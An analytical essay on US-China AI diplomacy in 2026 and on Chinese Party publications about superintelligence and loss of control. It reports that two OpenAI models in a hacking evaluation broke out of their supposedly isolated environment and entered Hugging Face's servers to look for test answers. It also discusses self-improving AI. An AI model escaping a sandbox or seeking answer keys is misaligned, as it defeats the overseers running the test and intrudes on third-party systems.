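During Xi's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI. The White House fact sheet that Stan quotes calls these the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, covering "risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. It also announces a channel for communicating about AI incidents but does not define an incident. American officials had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that threatened national security.

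Such a channel could be useful if, for example, an American AI agent broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese network. A quick call might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. But the caller would have to admit that one of its best models had escaped, perhaps before anyone else had noticed, so each side would be tempted to stay quiet. The channel is a modest measure that governments could support whatever they believe about how capable AI will become.

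The name of the "Super Intelligence" dialogue is misleading, because when Beijing joined, it did not endorse the idea that machines will far surpass people. President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" as the name for the whole field, and the White House said he and Xi had agreed to use it. China's foreign ministry was polite but vaguer, saying that it "attaches importance" to the new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). In November, Chinese state media still used the ordinary word for AI in their account of Xi's next meeting with Trump.

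That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In Xinhua's Russian-language report, Xi devoted one sentence to AI, between remarks on cooperation against crime and a warning about Taiwan. He said the two countries should step up contact and coordination, prevent the risks of AI and keep it under human control.

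American officials described a larger result. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong (jacquesthibs, 2026), quotes Trump as saying the next day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Xi and President Biden had set a precedent in November 2024 by affirming that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's wording covers far more weapons but is looser, since a person can be "involved" by approving a machine's list of targets.

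The talks had no visible effect on the contest over chips. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. The American rule against renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

### What Party publications say about superintelligence

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi* published the strongest warning about advanced AI yet to appear in a leading Party journal. According to jacquesthibs, the article discussed an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) in which AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. In an intelligence explosion, AI becomes able to improve its own design, and each version is better at making the next. The usual Chinese term is 智能爆炸. Some Chinese readers took the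 phrase in *Qiushi* to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, but the warning about survival does not depend on the translation.

Matt Sheehan called the November warning in *Qiushi* the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi* is the theoretical journal of the Party's Central Committee, and many issues open with a text by Xi, but it also carries articles by much lower-ranking officials and scholars. In May 2026, for example, it published an article by Yu Xiaohui (余晓晖, 2026), the head of a research academy under the industry ministry. *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* treated AI as a matter of strategic competition. Publication in *Qiushi* therefore means that the Party is willing to have its officials read an article, but it carries far less weight than a Politburo decision. Some readers took the November warning as the journal's own view, and the warning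 did not call for slower development.

*People's Daily* had raised the subject ten months earlier, on 9 January 2026, when it printed a conversation between its commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi. Zeng works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. *China Daily* published excerpts in English the next month. Zeng described AGI as an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence and has broad uses. He said superintelligence would surpass people in every respect, develop its own consciousness and be hard to understand or control.

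Developers now shape a model's behaviour largely by training it on human ratings of its answers. Zeng expected this method to fail with superintelligence, and thought such a system would have to develop empathy and altruism of its own. He wanted countries with advanced AI to take on more responsibility for preventing reckless development. He said it was better to "slow down a bit" than to risk something irreversible.

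A leader who agreed with Zeng could want AGI as a powerful tool and still oppose superintelligence, so in the dispute over Beijing's motives, official worry about superintelligence is not evidence against the AGI view. jacquesthibs has the impression that many people in Chinese AI companies similarly believe in AGI but not in anything far beyond it. Zeng also used 通用人工智能 (general AI) in its stronger sense, in the same newspaper that had given the term a weaker meaning in 2023. Officials who read the five-year plan's clause on general AI two months later could easily have taken it to mean human-level machines.

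Other authors in the Party press are unconvinced. Yang Jianlei (杨建磊, 2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, argued that AI is a new tool of production, not "digital life" or a separate mind. The essay appeared in *Hongqi Wengao*, a less senior journal from the publisher of *Qiushi*. Yang warned that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgement, and wanted China to use its factories and state coordination to find a path that relies less on enormous amounts of compute.

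An accident in July gave the more worried authors a real case. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, were taking a test of their hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. They broke out, inferred that the model-sharing site Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and got into its servers. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, compared them to students who climb out of an exam and search the teacher's desk for the answers. Zhong wrote that more and more people regard loss of control as a real danger, but rejected any halt to development and blamed the accident on America's market-led approach and weak attention to safety.

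Two months later, Beijing rejected a September call by American AI executives for slower development, as *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports. If the warnings in the Party press were only a tactic to hold back the leading country, Beijing might have welcomed the proposal. It may have feared that a pause would preserve the American lead.

At least some of the people who approve the warnings thus probably mean them, but diplomacy could still explain the timing, since an article about human survival just before a summit would help Xi present China as a responsible partner. Officials could also worry about control without believing that AGI is near, because the models that broke into Hugging Face already existed. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have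 been preparing for some of the same risks that worry researchers at Anthropic. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), thinks Beijing is more afraid that people will use AI to tear society apart. The security minister's list of risks supports her view, since it puts political security first.

Accepting limits on its own AI development would be better evidence of what Beijing believes than any of these articles. The government could require laboratories to test whether a model can escape or improve itself before they use it internally, or it could limit the largest training runs. Its registration rules do neither, and its guidance on loss of control does not bind companies.

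### The dispute over a race to AGI

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued in a 2025 Wire China article that the story of a US-China race to AGI is misleading. They say the real race is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. OpenAI and others have cited competition with China when asking for more power stations, fewer state laws and access to copyrighted material for training. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think this language also discourages cooperation that China wants. As examples of China's interest in cooperating, they cite a Chinese counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, which opened in February 2025, and the action plan on AI governance that Premier Li Qiang announced that summer.

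*Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) objects to the idea of an AI race on historical grounds. It places AI in a long Chinese tradition of treating science as a means of development and state-building. A state with that tradition would invest heavily in AI even if the United States had no AI.

Events since 2025 have supported only part of Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's case. The September agreement shows that the two governments can at least set up talks on AI risk while they compete. But Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's statement that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority needs qualifying now that officials are instructed under the five-year plan to explore paths towards general AI.

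People who believe there is an AGI race answer that China's present intentions are a poor guide to its future behavior. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to nuclear weapons. He thought China could compete once the Party "wakes up to AGI", especially if it could steal models from poorly guarded American laboratories. In his view, the United States needs a comfortable lead partly for safety, because a country only slightly ahead could not risk pausing to test its models.

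This argument is hard to refute with evidence of what Beijing is doing now, but China's chip supply limits how quickly it could change course. If China's leaders decided to race in 2027, their domestic chip industry would still be far smaller than Nvidia's, and they would need chips to run even stolen models. If Washington tightens controls because it expects a race, it could help cause one by giving Chinese leaders more reason to think that falling behind would be dangerous.

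*Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls China's advanced AI systems a "serious and growing threat" to American security. This argument does not depend on AGI. A Chinese model that helps an attacker break into a power company is dangerous whether its developers were aiming for AGI or a better office assistant. That danger is a good reason to watch Chinese capabilities closely, but it does not show that Beijing is racing to build AGI, and the two problems could call for different policies. Joint work to prevent criminal cyberattacks, for example, makes more sense if neither government thinks the other is about to gain a decisive advantage.

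Talk of overtaking America is also common in China. *中国人工智能大跃进的智障逻辑* (Fang Shimin 方舟子, 2026) describes a meeting at Tsinghua University where a vice-dean from Peking University predicted that China would surpass the United States in AI within three to five years, partly because of its central leadership and whole-nation system. Fang, a science writer and critic of the government, replied that America leads without either. He also claimed that China could not have a public debate about whether AI is dangerous, but the January conversation in *People's Daily* contradicts this. Surpassing the United States "in AI" could mean having better robots or more users, so the prediction is evidence of rivalry more than of a race to AGI.

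The idea of a race to AGI fits Chinese companies better than it fits the Chinese state. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that repeatedly improves itself "a very plain idea". If self-improvement works, a company could bring China into a race before the Politburo has decided whether it wants one.
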